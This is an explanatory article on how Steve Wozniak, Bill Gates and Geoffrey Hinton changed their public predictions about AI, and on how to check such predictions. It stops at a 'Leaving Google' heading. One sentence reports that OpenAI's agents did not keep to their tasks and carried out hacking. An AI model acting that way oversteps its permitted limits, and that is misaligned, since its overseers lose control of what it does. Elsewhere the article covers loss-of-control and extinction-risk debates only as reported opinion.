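# How Prominent Technologists Changed Their Public Predictions About AI, and How to Judge Those Predictions

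## What the predictions cover and how to tell whether one has changed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do tasks that require intelligence in people, such as recognising a face, holding a conversation or proving a theorem. Since the 2000s, some of the best-known people in technology have made public predictions about AI, and several of them later said something very different. The two main cases are Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft, and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods that current systems use. According to the popular account, both men went from boosterism to warnings of catastrophe. Boosterism means public promotion that stresses a technology's benefits and how soon it will arrive, and says little about its risks. Warnings of catastrophe are public statements that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent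 loss of human control. Checking that account requires the dates of a few events, a way to break a prediction into its parts, and some care with old news reports.

### From image recognition to the open letters

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. For a long time most AI researchers thought the approach was unlikely to succeed. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in ImageNet, a yearly photo-labelling contest. It got about 15% of the test pictures wrong, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. The big technology companies then rebuilt much of their AI research around the method.

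Worry about where this might lead reached a wide public in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom popularised the title word, which means AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In a review of the book, Brundage (2015) outlines its three parts, which cover how superintelligence might come about, the dangers, and strategies for dealing with them. Bostrom feared loss of control more than malice. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Several famous people in technology voiced the same fear within months.

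In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, four games to one. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a neural network trained to predict text. OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023.

Two open letters followed that spring. People often conflate them, though they call for different things. One came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, and was dated 22 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily. The institute expressed its fears as questions about propaganda, the automation of every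 job, and nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The laboratories were to spend the pause writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The institute also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic material and liability for harm. It held out the prospect of "a flourishing future with AI" and stated that it was not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

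On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The statement includes no date, probability or policy. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

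By late 2026 the strongest systems write software, produce new mathematics and work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agents do not always keep to the task. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) lists hacking by OpenAI's agents among the events that Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, was looking back on when the newspaper *Libération* interviewed him that autumn.

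### Five claims in one prediction

A public prediction about AI usually combines five separate claims: what AI will be able to do (capability), when it will be able to do it (date), what that will do to society (effect), how dangerous it is (danger), and what people should do about it (remedy). A speaker can hold almost any combination of these claims.

Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, gives an example from a podcast interview released on 6 December 2026. Altman expected models much smarter than people, and mentioned nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. He named no year, but put humanity "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow or control. These claims are fairly pure boosterism, but Altman also said he had "not super-high" confidence that full recursive self-improvement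 (AI that improves itself without human input) could be switched on without anything going wrong. He therefore wanted limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go", a conclusion he found hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

That interview is both booster and alarmist, and the two positions don't contradict each other. People who are alarmed about AI normally believe it will be powerful and will arrive soon, because a weak technology fifty years away would give them little reason for alarm. The same goes for the three laboratory heads who signed the extinction statement while their companies trained the systems in question.

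Jensen Huang has every reason to think AI important, because he runs Nvidia, whose chips train most of the large models. But he calls predictions that AI could destroy humanity in a few years irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. Jordan is doubtful about both AI's capability and its danger. He told Cerf that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term, and that the real harm comes from letting such talk dominate public debate. Huang and Jordan agree about danger but would probably disagree about capability, and a single scale from booster to alarmist cannot show both.

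"He has turned against AI" can therefore describe several different events. A speaker who moves the predicted date from 2060 to 2030 and changes nothing else will sound far more worried. So will a speaker who has held the same fear for years and only now mentions it, even though that belief has not changed. A person's stance, meaning their general attitude to AI at a given date, summarizes the five claims, so it can shift for many reasons.

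Signatures need the same treatment. The pause letter proposed a remedy, so a signature on it is evidence of the signer's view of that remedy and little else. The institute made this point in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wrote that signers did not all agree with the letter "a hundred percent", and it told readers who still thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as people) was hype, "That's OK". By contrast, people who signed the May sentence accepted that a risk of extinction exists and deserves priority, without endorsing any particular measure against it.

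### How to establish that someone has changed

Steve Wozniak, the engineer who founded Apple with Steve Jobs in 1976, is a useful test case because he has publicly changed his mind about AI more than once and reporters have often misreported what he said. In his best-known remark, he told the *Australian Financial Review* in a March 2015 interview, "Computers are going to take over from humans, no question." The procedure has five steps, and his record shows how each can fail.

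Checking whether a prediction has changed starts with the speaker's exact words and the date they were spoken, because paraphrase is the most common source of error. VentureBeat quoted Wozniak's "no question" line and his statement that the future is "scary and very bad for people". The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described the same interview in much milder terms in *Wozniak concerned about AI* (Tegmark, 2015), writing only that recent progress had led Wozniak to start considering the possibility. Quartz kept a hedge that other outlets dropped, that the physical limits of computer chips might stop or slow the machines.

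Dates are even less reliable, because a web page often carries the date of its last upload. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a third appeal, its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". Wozniak signed it. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), announces the launch as happening "today" but is dated 27 March 2026. The institute's list of open letters gives 22 September 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms the October launch, since it was published on 22 October 2025. The date matters because the Apple news site MacDailyNews reported on 24 March 2026, in *Apple co-founder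 Steve Wozniak is 'not a fan' of AI* (2026), that Wozniak found AI unreliable. Going by the press release's date, he would seem to have dismissed AI three days before calling for a ban, when in fact he signed the statement five months before that report.

Readers also need to separate a speaker's own claims from those the speaker or reporter is quoting. Trusted Reviews' *Apple's Steve Wozniak* reported that Wozniak suggested in the 2015 interview that AI could outstrip human intellect in 30 years. O Globo (2015), a Brazilian newspaper, attributed the 30-year forecast to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer famous for predicting the singularity. O Globo's account is more likely to be right, because 30 years from 2015 is 2045, the year Kurzweil gives for the singularity, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) records. Wozniak gave no date of his own in that interview.

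The next step is to convert every "in N years" into a calendar year, counting from the day of the remark. Someone who says "in thirty years" in both 2015 and 2025 sounds consistent but has moved the forecast from 2045 to 2055. If they had said "twenty years" in 2015 and "ten years" in 2025, they would have sounded more urgent, but the forecast would have stayed at 2035. Some phrases give only a range. In 2011 Wozniak, then 60, expected true artificial intelligence in his lifetime, which means by about 2050 at the latest. Recording his forecast as "2050" would make it more precise than what he said.

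Two predictions can be compared only if they answer the same question. Kurzweil has a second date, 2029, for an AI that can do "everything that any human being can do", and a reader who compared it with 2045 could wrongly conclude that he had moved his prediction by 16 years. With Wozniak, the ambiguous phrase is "take over". In March 2015 he meant that fast machines would push slow people out of running companies. Then a MacDailyNews (2015) report dated 2 May quoted him as saying, "The machines won 200 years ago." He later explained to the magazine Cosmos that he had meant machines replacing workers, so the remark is about the Industrial Revolution and shouldn't be counted as a prediction of machine rule.

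Finally, a record of someone's earlier view is better evidence than their memory of it. In March 2015 Wozniak said that he had long dismissed Kurzweil's idea. Yet in June 2011 he had told a business congress on Australia's Gold Coast that "we lost the battle to the machines long ago", that people would end up as pampered pets, and that "you can never turn them off". The International Business Times' *Steve Wozniak* has the fullest account, and Oneindia's *Machines to dominate humans in near future* (2011), a report from 6 June, establishes the date. In February 2023 he gave a different account of his earlier view, telling CNBC that he had once been convinced computers would have feelings "by a certain date" and had then changed his mind. MacDailyNews' *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) excerpts that interview. The 2011 reports fit his 2023 account much better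 than his 2015 one.

Records are flawed too, because they are patchy. In a February 2014 headline, MacDailyNews (2014) reported that Wozniak doubted computers would ever be conscious. He may have been sceptical for a time before the 2015 interview and later remembered that period as longer than it was, or he may have thought consciousness was a separate matter. The Gold Coast reports also share their most quotable sentence, so they may come from a single source.

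### Which of Wozniak's claims moved

Wozniak's fear of March 2015 lasted about three months. By 25 June, *Apple's co-founder* (Snyder, 2015) was reporting a talk in Austin, Texas, at which he said he had got over it. (The International Business Times' *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* places the talk in Austria.) He still expected machines to become smarter than people and take charge, but not for "hundreds of years", which means no earlier than about 2200. He also thought this would be "really good for humans", because machines that smart would know to look after nature, which includes people. He had greatly changed his predictions of when this would happen and how dangerous it would be, but not of what machines would eventually be able to do.

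Wozniak next changed his prediction about what AI would be capable of. In October 2016, in Business Insider's *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says he's not concerned about AI anymore*, he argued that Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a computer chip can do, would not produce machines that think as people do, and that machines lack the intuition to ask what to do next. The physical limit, which he had raised as a hedge in March 2015, was now a main reason he was not concerned. If independent machine minds did somehow arise, he said, they would be "partners of humans".

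Many readers will know of Wozniak's reversal from a forum in Stockholm on 24 January 2018, where, CNBC reported, he said "I reversed myself". MacDailyNews' *Woz explains why he no longer agrees with Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking* (2018) repeated the story a month later. The change was already two and a half years old. A researcher who relied only on the CNBC story would date it to 2018 and look for a cause after AlphaGo instead of before it.

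On 29 March 2023 Fortune (2023) named Wozniak among the signers of the pause letter. The institute admitted that pranksters had put false names on the early list, but Wozniak's own interviews confirm that he signed. His explanation does not suggest that he had changed his mind about AI, even though he had told CNBC only seven weeks earlier that "we would still be in control" of clever machines, and GPT-4 had come out in between. Pringle (2023), in *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak isn't scared of A.I.*, reports that he signed because "the people I trust were going in this direction", not because of anything he had read about the technology. He was worried that people who send spam and steal passwords would now have a stronger tool, not about AI itself, and he thought worldwide regulation was impossible. Taylor (2023), in *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says a human needs to be held responsible*,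 reports that he told the BBC a few days later that a human being should answer for what AI produces.

So in 2023 he proposed a different remedy, and the danger he described came from people rather than machines. It is harder to say whether his worry about misuse was new, because reporters between 2015 and 2018 mostly wanted to hear about robots taking over. Even in the cheerful Austin talk, he had warned that connected devices in the home could be used against their owners.

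| Claim | March 2015 | June 2015 to 2018 | Spring 2023 | October 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Machines will outthink people | At first yes, eventually; from 2016 he doubts it | Solves single problems, not "the whole life" | "No sign yet" of replacing people |
| Date | None of his own | "Hundreds of years" (June 2015) | None | None |
| Effect | Slow humans lose their place in companies | People live as pets or partners | Much good, and worse fraud | People grow dependent |
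| Danger | "Scary and very bad" | None that worries him | Criminals with better tools | Implied by the signature, not spelled out |
| Remedy | None | None | Six-month pause, light regulation | No superintelligence until safe and wanted |

The last column differs from the others. Wozniak signed a call to ban superintelligence, but in March 2026 he told CNN that he saw no sign that anyone understands the brain well enough to replace a human being, according to Tom's Guide's *'I am not a fan of AI'*. He also complained to Fox Business that chatbots fail to answer the question, in *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak says he's 'not a fan' of AI*. Neither "booster" nor "alarmist" fits him, because he is unimpressed by AI and also wants its strongest form prohibited.

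The position is still coherent. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the 2025 text as a principle rather than a near-term policy. The principle is that nobody should take a step with a substantial chance of bringing about superintelligence under present conditions. Someone who thinks that step is far away can easily sign. Wozniak's signature therefore does not show that his fear of March 2015 has returned, and nothing in his interviews since suggests that it has. He has also made no dated forecast, a claim that something specific will happen by a stated time, so his predictions cannot be scored as several of Gates's can.

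## Bill Gates's record: what he said about AI from 2007 to 2026

Wozniak's views survive mostly in interviews, but Gates has published his own essays on intelligent machines since 2007, so readers can check much of his record against what he wrote. In 2007 he used the personal computer (PC) as his model for what would come next, but in December 2026 he called the comparison "totally misleading".

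### Robots as the next personal computer

When Gates was chairman of Microsoft, he argued in *A Robot in Every Home*, an article for *Scientific American*, that robotics would grow much as the PC industry had (Gates, 2007). The article begins by describing a young industry with few common standards, in which a few established firms sold specialised machines and start-ups sold toys and gadgets. Gates thought this description fitted robotics as well as it fitted computing in the mid-1970s, when he and Paul Allen founded Microsoft. He compared factory robots to mainframes, the big, expensive computers that organisations used before PCs.

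His evidence was mostly about cost and engineering. The price of laser range finders, which robots use to measure distance, had fallen from about $10,000 to $2,000 in a few years. The best driverless vehicle in a 2004 desert race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, broke down after 7.4 miles. Five vehicles finished the race a year later.

Robotics lacked common software, so builders usually had to start each machine from scratch. According to Gates, Microsoft's programming language BASIC had solved the same problem for early home computers by letting a program written for one machine run on another. He spent a good part of the article explaining Microsoft Robotics Studio, a kit of programming tools that was the company's candidate to do the same for robots. He also expected many household robots to be wireless accessories that relied on a home PC for heavy computing. Gates was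 chairman of Microsoft, which supplied the software for most home PCs, so the article was partly a pitch for its products.

Gates was more careful about timing than his article's title suggests. He wrote that no one could say with any certainty "when—or even if" the industry would reach critical mass, and the article's market figures for specific years come from trade bodies and a government ministry. He was also modest about what machines could do. Programs could already identify spoken words quite well, but he called getting machines to understand those words in context "a far greater challenge".

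The only dangers he described were mechanical ones, such as a robot that might fall down the stairs or run into a wall because it processes its sensor readings too slowly. He wrote nothing about lost jobs, criminal use or loss of control. He thought it quite likely that robots would provide "physical assistance and even companionship for the elderly". A box printed with the article describes an office worker who uses a desktop PC to monitor the robots that clean his floors, fold his laundry and care for his bedridden mother.

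This is boosterism by the definition used here, although Gates was unusually frank about the date. It is weak evidence that he thought superintelligence was safe, because he was writing about machines that vacuum floors and inspect pipelines and did not address that question.

### Worried in 2015, but against slowing down

On 21 January 2015, Medium published an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked Gates whether AI threatened society or even human survival. The forum thread *Bill Gates* reproduces his answer, in which he called the question "definitely important to worry about" and separated two threats. The first was that machines might replace workers too fast for society to adjust. He did not expect this to be dramatic within ten years, but thought it could be in 20 to 30 (2035 to 2045). The second, longer-term threat was "so-called strong AI" that controls resources and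 has goals that conflict with those of people.

Gates said both deserved study, but he was "certainly not in the camp" that wanted to "stop things or slow things down". He then placed himself closer to Elon Musk and Bill Joy than to Google. One reader in the thread found this odd, because Joy, a computer scientist, had argued in 2000 for halting research in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology. But Gates's statements are consistent, because he shared much of Joy's worry about the danger while opposing a halt to research.

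He discussed the subject again later that month on the discussion site Reddit. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* quotes him as saying he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, and that this should be good "if we manage it well". He expected the worry to come "a few decades after that", and said he did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

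Gates gave no year for either stage. The interview and the Reddit answer together suggest that he expected dangerous superintelligence around the middle of the century or later, but this inference rests on two loose remarks and is too vague to record as a dated forecast. He was clearer that automation would come first, with time to manage it, and that superintelligence would follow a good while later.

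In 2017 Gates proposed taxing robots that replace workers. When he later revived the idea, GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that critics had widely dismissed it the first time.

### Two essays and a signature in 2023

A week after OpenAI released GPT-4, Gates published *The Age of AI has Begun*, the essay that people most often cite as proof of his enthusiasm. He wrote that only two demonstrations of technology in his life had struck him as revolutionary. The first, in 1980, was of the graphical user interface, the windows and icons that replaced typed commands. The second came from OpenAI. In mid-2022 he had challenged the company to train an AI to pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, a university-level test for American school pupils, and he expected this to take a few years. Within a few months, OpenAI showed him a system that answered 59 of 60 questions correctly,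 according to PC Gamer.

Gates ranked AI with the microprocessor, the PC, the internet and the mobile phone, but Fortune (2023) reported that he also expected it to be a bigger force for change than the PC and, above all, a faster one. He was still comparing AI to the computer, but he had begun to expect faster change than that comparison implied. The essay mentions the possibility of AI running out of control, which he thought no more urgent than it had been before the latest advances.

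In May he told ABC that he was "scared" of AI falling into the wrong hands. Bove (2023) contrasted him with the signers of the pause letter, since Gates argued that the technology might already be impossible to stop. At the end of the month he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In July he published *The Risks of AI Are Real but Manageable*, which compared the moment to the early years of the car, before speed limits and seat belts.

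Gates did not have to change his mind between signing the statement on extinction in May and writing about manageable risks in July. Someone can believe that a risk deserves the same priority as nuclear war and also that people can manage it, as they have so far managed nuclear weapons. The July essay was also mainly about problems already present or close, such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Gates set aside what would happen with an AI that could learn any task, so "manageable" does not cover the superintelligence he had worried about in 2015.

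### "Optimism with Footnotes"

By August 2025, Gates admitted that the speed of AI "surprises" even him (Fortune, 2025). In his annual letter of 9 January 2026, reprinted in Pringle's *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full* (2026), he still described himself as an optimist, mainly because of AI. He hoped AI would provide medical advice at any time, better guidance for poor farmers than the richest farmers get today, and teaching that adapts to each pupil.

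The last footnote was also about AI. Gates wrote that AI would change society more than anything else people have created, that there is "no upper limit" on how intelligent it can become, and that progress would not level off before passing human ability. He named bad actors and the job market as two big challenges for the next decade. He rated the risk of a non-government group using openly available AI tools to design a biological weapon as greater than the risk of a natural pandemic.

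Any account of when Gates began to warn of catastrophe should include that sentence, because an engineered pandemic could cause mass death. He wrote it in a letter with "optimism" in its title, more than seven months before newspapers presented him as newly alarmed. But loss of control was not one of his two challenges. He advised using 2026 to prepare and did not propose slowing anything down.

In January Gates still thought the history of computing was a useful guide to what would happen to jobs. Cheaper computing had expanded the market for it, and he thought cheaper programming might do the same for software. He also said society could decide "there are some areas we don't want to use AI in", and by August he had developed that remark into one of his main proposals.

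### August 2026: "a very high chance of a net negative outcome"

On 26 August Gates published *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, an essay of nearly 6,000 words, and gave interviews about it. He asked for a plan "to ensure that the good outweighs the bad" and described three groups of harms: many jobs would disappear for good, AI would help people "(and perhaps AIs)" to do more harm, and AI companions could stunt children's development and replace human relationships. An abridged reprint, *Guest essay*, preserves much of his argument in his original English.

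Gates saw no reason to expect new kinds of work to replace the jobs lost to AI, as office work had replaced farming for Americans. That earlier change took generations, he argued, and the new jobs needed human thought, which AI can substitute for. He recalled that US unemployment reached about 25% in 1933 and eventually fell as the economy recovered. Job losses from AI might never reach that level, he wrote, but they would not reverse when the economy recovered.

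He was blunter in person. *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (Fried, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on "the current course and speed". He thought the benefits were arriving a bit slowly, while most of the harms, except those from robots, were "imminent". He told The New York Times that he did not like saying innovation "may be a net negative", adding "But that's where we are". The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the interview, as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026).

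Gates's "very high chance" refers to a "net negative" outcome, meaning that the harms outweigh the benefits. A world of mass unemployment, constant fraud and lonely children would qualify even if no one lost control of a machine, so his estimate is different from the probabilities some researchers give for human extinction. Gates gave no number, and he made the estimate conditional on governments carrying on as they are. He was trying to get them to change course, so he would consider it a success if his prediction turned out to be wrong.

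He was less definite about loss of control, but his view had changed. He told GeekWire that he used to think of it as something to worry about "many years from now" and was no longer sure. His memory matches the record on this point, since he wrote in 2015 that the concern would come "a few decades after" the first wave of automation. He also listed thresholds at which people in AI had once said the industry should stop and think, including easier bioweapons, large job losses and losing control of the technology. He said, "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds."

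#### The second answer on slowing down

Gates wrote in the essay that if someone had "a credible plan for slowing down AI advances globally", he would "likely support it". His next sentence, as Fried quotes it, was "However, I don't think that's going to happen."

In 2015 Gates rejected slowing down AI on principle, while describing a danger he thought was decades away. By August 2026 he accepted the idea in principle but doubted that it was practical. He would likely support a slowdown if there were a credible, global plan for one, but he did not propose such a plan or ask any laboratory to stop. Signers of the 2023 pause letter had asked for more than he did.

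Gates wrote that he had wanted innovation to go faster for as long as he could remember. He wished for more time with AI because its benefits and problems were arriving together, and he said the people with the least room to adjust would be workers such as someone earning $20 an hour who loses a job to a robot that costs $10 an hour.

#### What he proposed instead

Gates put new institutions first. *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026) includes longer extracts from the essay, in which he argues that a labour ministry may understand the job market but not model safety, and a competition regulator may understand monopolies but not AI's effects on children. He therefore wanted national bodies that set priorities across departments, and an international organisation that draws on nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone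 layer. He conceded that this would take years and require some cooperation between the United States and China, and that governments act slowly, if at all.

His second proposal was "Human Reserved", a category of work that machines could do but that society keeps for people. He compared it to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but choose not to. Some reasons for reserving work are economic, because a 55-year-old construction worker cannot simply retrain to work in a care home and be expected to like it. Other reasons are unrelated to employment. For example, he wrote that a robot could tell a patient that a disease is incurable, but that "it shouldn't."

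The idea came partly from the people who looked after his father, who died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. Gates called their work "irreplaceably human". In 2007 he had looked forward to robots keeping elderly people company, so he changed his view of what machines should do, which progress in AI cannot fully explain.

He admitted that he did not know who would decide which work to reserve, how to stop companies from cheating, or what would happen to trade when one country lets robots make a product and another does not. He told GeekWire that he had been working through ways to raise the reserved share of work to 40%, using shorter workdays and earlier retirement to spread the rest, and that he had discussed it with the chatbot Claude.

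The third proposal was a tax on robots and on tokens, the small units of text in which companies measure and sell AI use. American employers pay payroll tax when they hire a person but can usually deduct the cost of a robot straight away, so the tax system favours robots. Gates wanted to shift the incentive a little towards hiring people and spend the revenue on retraining and a stronger safety net, with exemptions for uses such as cheaper medicine and education. Economists object that such a tax is inefficient. Gates agreed, but replied that a country made much richer by AI could accept some inefficiency to keep people in work.

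In the interviews, Gates also demanded mandatory monitoring of any AI model that can design new molecules, because that ability could help someone engineer a disease. The rule would cover free models as well as commercial ones. The White House had set up voluntary testing before release, which Gates scorned: "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented? No, thanks!"

### The December letter to Congress

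On 4 December 2026 Gates published *My open letter to Congress about AI*, which set out seven steps for the incoming US Congress's first 100 days. In it he disputed the argument that AI's effect on society would be like that of PCs and the internet, "transformative, but neither radical nor rapid". He called that analogy "totally misleading" because, he wrote, AI is "the first technology that can think like a human".

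Gates had not entirely disowned his 2007 article. The article used the PC mainly to explain how a new industry gets started, through standards, cheap parts and shared software, and that comparison could still hold for robots. In 2026 he objected to using it to predict gradual, familiar social change. But the 2007 article ended by suggesting that robots could change work and daily life as profoundly as the PC had, and in January 2026 he was still drawing on computing's history to think about jobs. By December he no longer trusted the PC as a measure of what AI would do to society.

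Gates's wording also became firmer in smaller ways. In August he expected AI to become substantially better than people at "many tasks", which became "most tasks" in December. He described his feelings about its speed as "more complicated" than with other inventions in August, and as "different" in December.

Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, lists the steps in his order:

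1. Lawmakers and their staff use AI in their own work.
2. Congress funds trials of AI in public services, with human help still available.
3. A single office in the executive branch directs AI policy.
4. The government tracks job losses, starts retraining now, and changes tax rules to favour employment.
5. Companies share safety evaluations before release and report serious incidents, and regulators get powers of enforcement.
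6. Federal standards govern AI companions used by children, with age checks.
7. The country strengthens its defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.

The fifth step goes further than the summary suggests. *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) reports that Gates wants to forbid the release of sufficiently powerful models if users can remove their safeguards. This would most affect open models, which anyone can download and alter. Gates also said he agreed with recent essays by Amodei of Anthropic and by Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI that propose restrictions and safety standards.

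On jobs, *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) quotes Gates's view that only the federal government can respond "at the necessary scale", as it did in the Depression and during COVID. None of the seven steps is a global slowdown, and in the first two Gates asks the government to use more AI.

### Where "optimist turns alarmist" fits the record

| Claim | 2007 | 2015 | 2023 | January 2026 | August to December 2026 |
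|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Useful robots, poor at understanding language | Superintelligence, eventually | As fundamental as the PC | Will pass human level, with no upper limit | "Soon" much better than people at most tasks |
| Date | "When—or even if" | Superintelligence a worry decades after the first automation | Faster than the PC revolution | Disruption of jobs has begun | Most harms "imminent" |
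| Effect | As profound as the PC | Good at first, if managed well | Bigger than the PC | Better health care and schooling, less work to go round | The same benefits, but harms likely to outweigh them |
| Danger | Robots that fall downstairs | Job losses, then machines with conflicting goals | Misuse, with extinction risk a priority | Bioterrorism and job losses | Those two, harm to children, and loss of control sooner than he expected |
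| Remedy | Shared software | Study, and no slowdown | No pause; rules, as for cars | Preparation | Binding rules, taxes, reserved jobs, and a slowdown if one were credible |

Gates was already concerned about superintelligence in 2015, the first year in this record in which he spoke about it, so his fear predates August 2026 by more than eleven years. That makes 2015 a fairer starting point than the first column, which the popular story usually compares with the last. The first column is about household robots and the last is about machines that out-think people, so comparing them breaks the rule that two predictions must answer the same question.

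Gates remained hopeful. He listed health and education among AI's benefits in every major statement he made in 2026, including the gloomiest, and he told GeekWire that he expects AI to do more good than harm in the poorest countries. When GeekWire asked whether he was still an optimist, he avoided the label and said, "I don't think being pessimistic is helpful." He had already proposed a robot tax in 2017.

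The story is right that Gates's views changed significantly and quickly. In January he expected "unprecedented progress" over the next decade, much of it due to AI. By August he thought the current course was more likely to lead to harm, wanted binding rules, and would consider the slowdown he had ruled out in 2015. His timeline changed most. He had expected the danger to come decades after the first automation, giving people time to manage the change, but now the two seemed to him to be arriving together.

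It is harder to say how far Gates's view of loss of control has moved. He has never given a probability for it, in 2015 or since. His statement that he is "no longer convinced" it is many years away could mean that he expects it in 2030 or only that he has stopped ruling that out.

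## Geoffrey Hinton's record: what he said about AI from 2007 to 2026

Unlike Gates, Hinton has given a range of years for the arrival of AI smarter than people and a percentage chance that it ends in disaster. Since 2023 he has repeated both so often that a reader can follow them almost from one interview to the next. The record before 2023 is thin. Its most useful parts are a 2016 forecast about radiologists, a technical talk, and a conversation that a reporter overheard.

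*‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) traces Hinton's career to 1972, when he took up neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh. Few researchers believed in them at the time. In the 1980s he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because, he said, he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon, which then funded most American AI research. After the image-recognition success of 2012, Google paid $44 million for the company he had started with two of his students, and he then divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

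### A talk about handwriting and documents

On 29 November 2007 Hinton gave a lecture at Google titled *The Next Generation of Neural Networks* (Hinton, 2007). In the abstract, he explained why the learning methods of the 1980s had disappointed people. Networks with many layers needed more labelled examples than anyone had and learned far too slowly. He proposed training one layer at a time and changing the goal, so that the network learned to produce data resembling its unlabelled examples. He reported that such networks beat other methods when labels were scarce and unlabelled data was plentiful.

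The blogger glinden (2007), who watched the talk, was struck by how much fun Hinton was having, in *Geoffrey Hinton on the next generation of NNets*. Hinton asked a model to "think" of the digit 2, called its internal activity its "brain state", and described the various shapes it recognised as a 2 as "what is going on in its mind". He dismissed a popular rival method as "a very clever type of perceptron". Perceptrons were an early and very limited kind of neural network. The applications were modest, mainly reading handwritten digits and finding similar documents quickly.

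Hinton made no promises about society in the talk's abstract, and glinden mentions none. The slide titles from another version of the talk, *The next generation of neural networks*, are all technical. The talk shows that Hinton was very confident in his method, but unlike Gates's robot article of the same year, it isn't boosterism. It also isn't evidence that he thought AI was safe, since he didn't discuss whether it was.

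### "No sooner than 2070"

Hinton's earlier view of the dangers of AI appears in *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a magazine profile of Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*. After Hinton gave the keynote at a 2015 conference at the Royal Society in London, the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian found him chatting with Bostrom. Khatchadourian reports that Hinton did not expect AI to be achieved for decades. "No sooner than 2070," Hinton said, adding that he was "in the camp that is hopeless".

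Bostrom asked whether Hinton meant that AI would not be a cause for good. "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people," Hinton replied. He believed that agencies like the US National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom then asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The answer reminded Khatchadourian of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb and said that people go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet".

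Khatchadourian also asked him whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but less intelligent things generally do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

The exchange is only a few lines long, and Hinton may have been joking. But a reporter wrote it down and published it that November, more than seven years before Hinton became famous for his warnings. His remarks seem pessimistic, since he expected governments to misuse the technology and doubted that people could control it.

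His date, however, was cautious. Khatchadourian cites a poll of AI researchers by Bostrom in which the median answer gave machines an even chance of reaching human level by 2050. Hinton's earliest date was 20 years later.

### Spring 2023

CBS interviewed Hinton in Toronto on 1 March 2023, according to the network's description, which the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted. That was two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the release cannot explain what he said. According to a University of Toronto summary, he said he had thought until quite recently that general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, and now thought it might be "20 years or less". When the interviewer suggested five years, he said he no longer completely ruled it out.

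The interviewer also asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. Hinton laughed, declined to give a number and said it was "not inconceivable". Much of his worry was still about politics, particularly what Vladimir Putin would do with autonomous weapons. In March 2023 he sounded much as he had at the Royal Society, except that the date he predicted was much nearer.

#### Leaving Google

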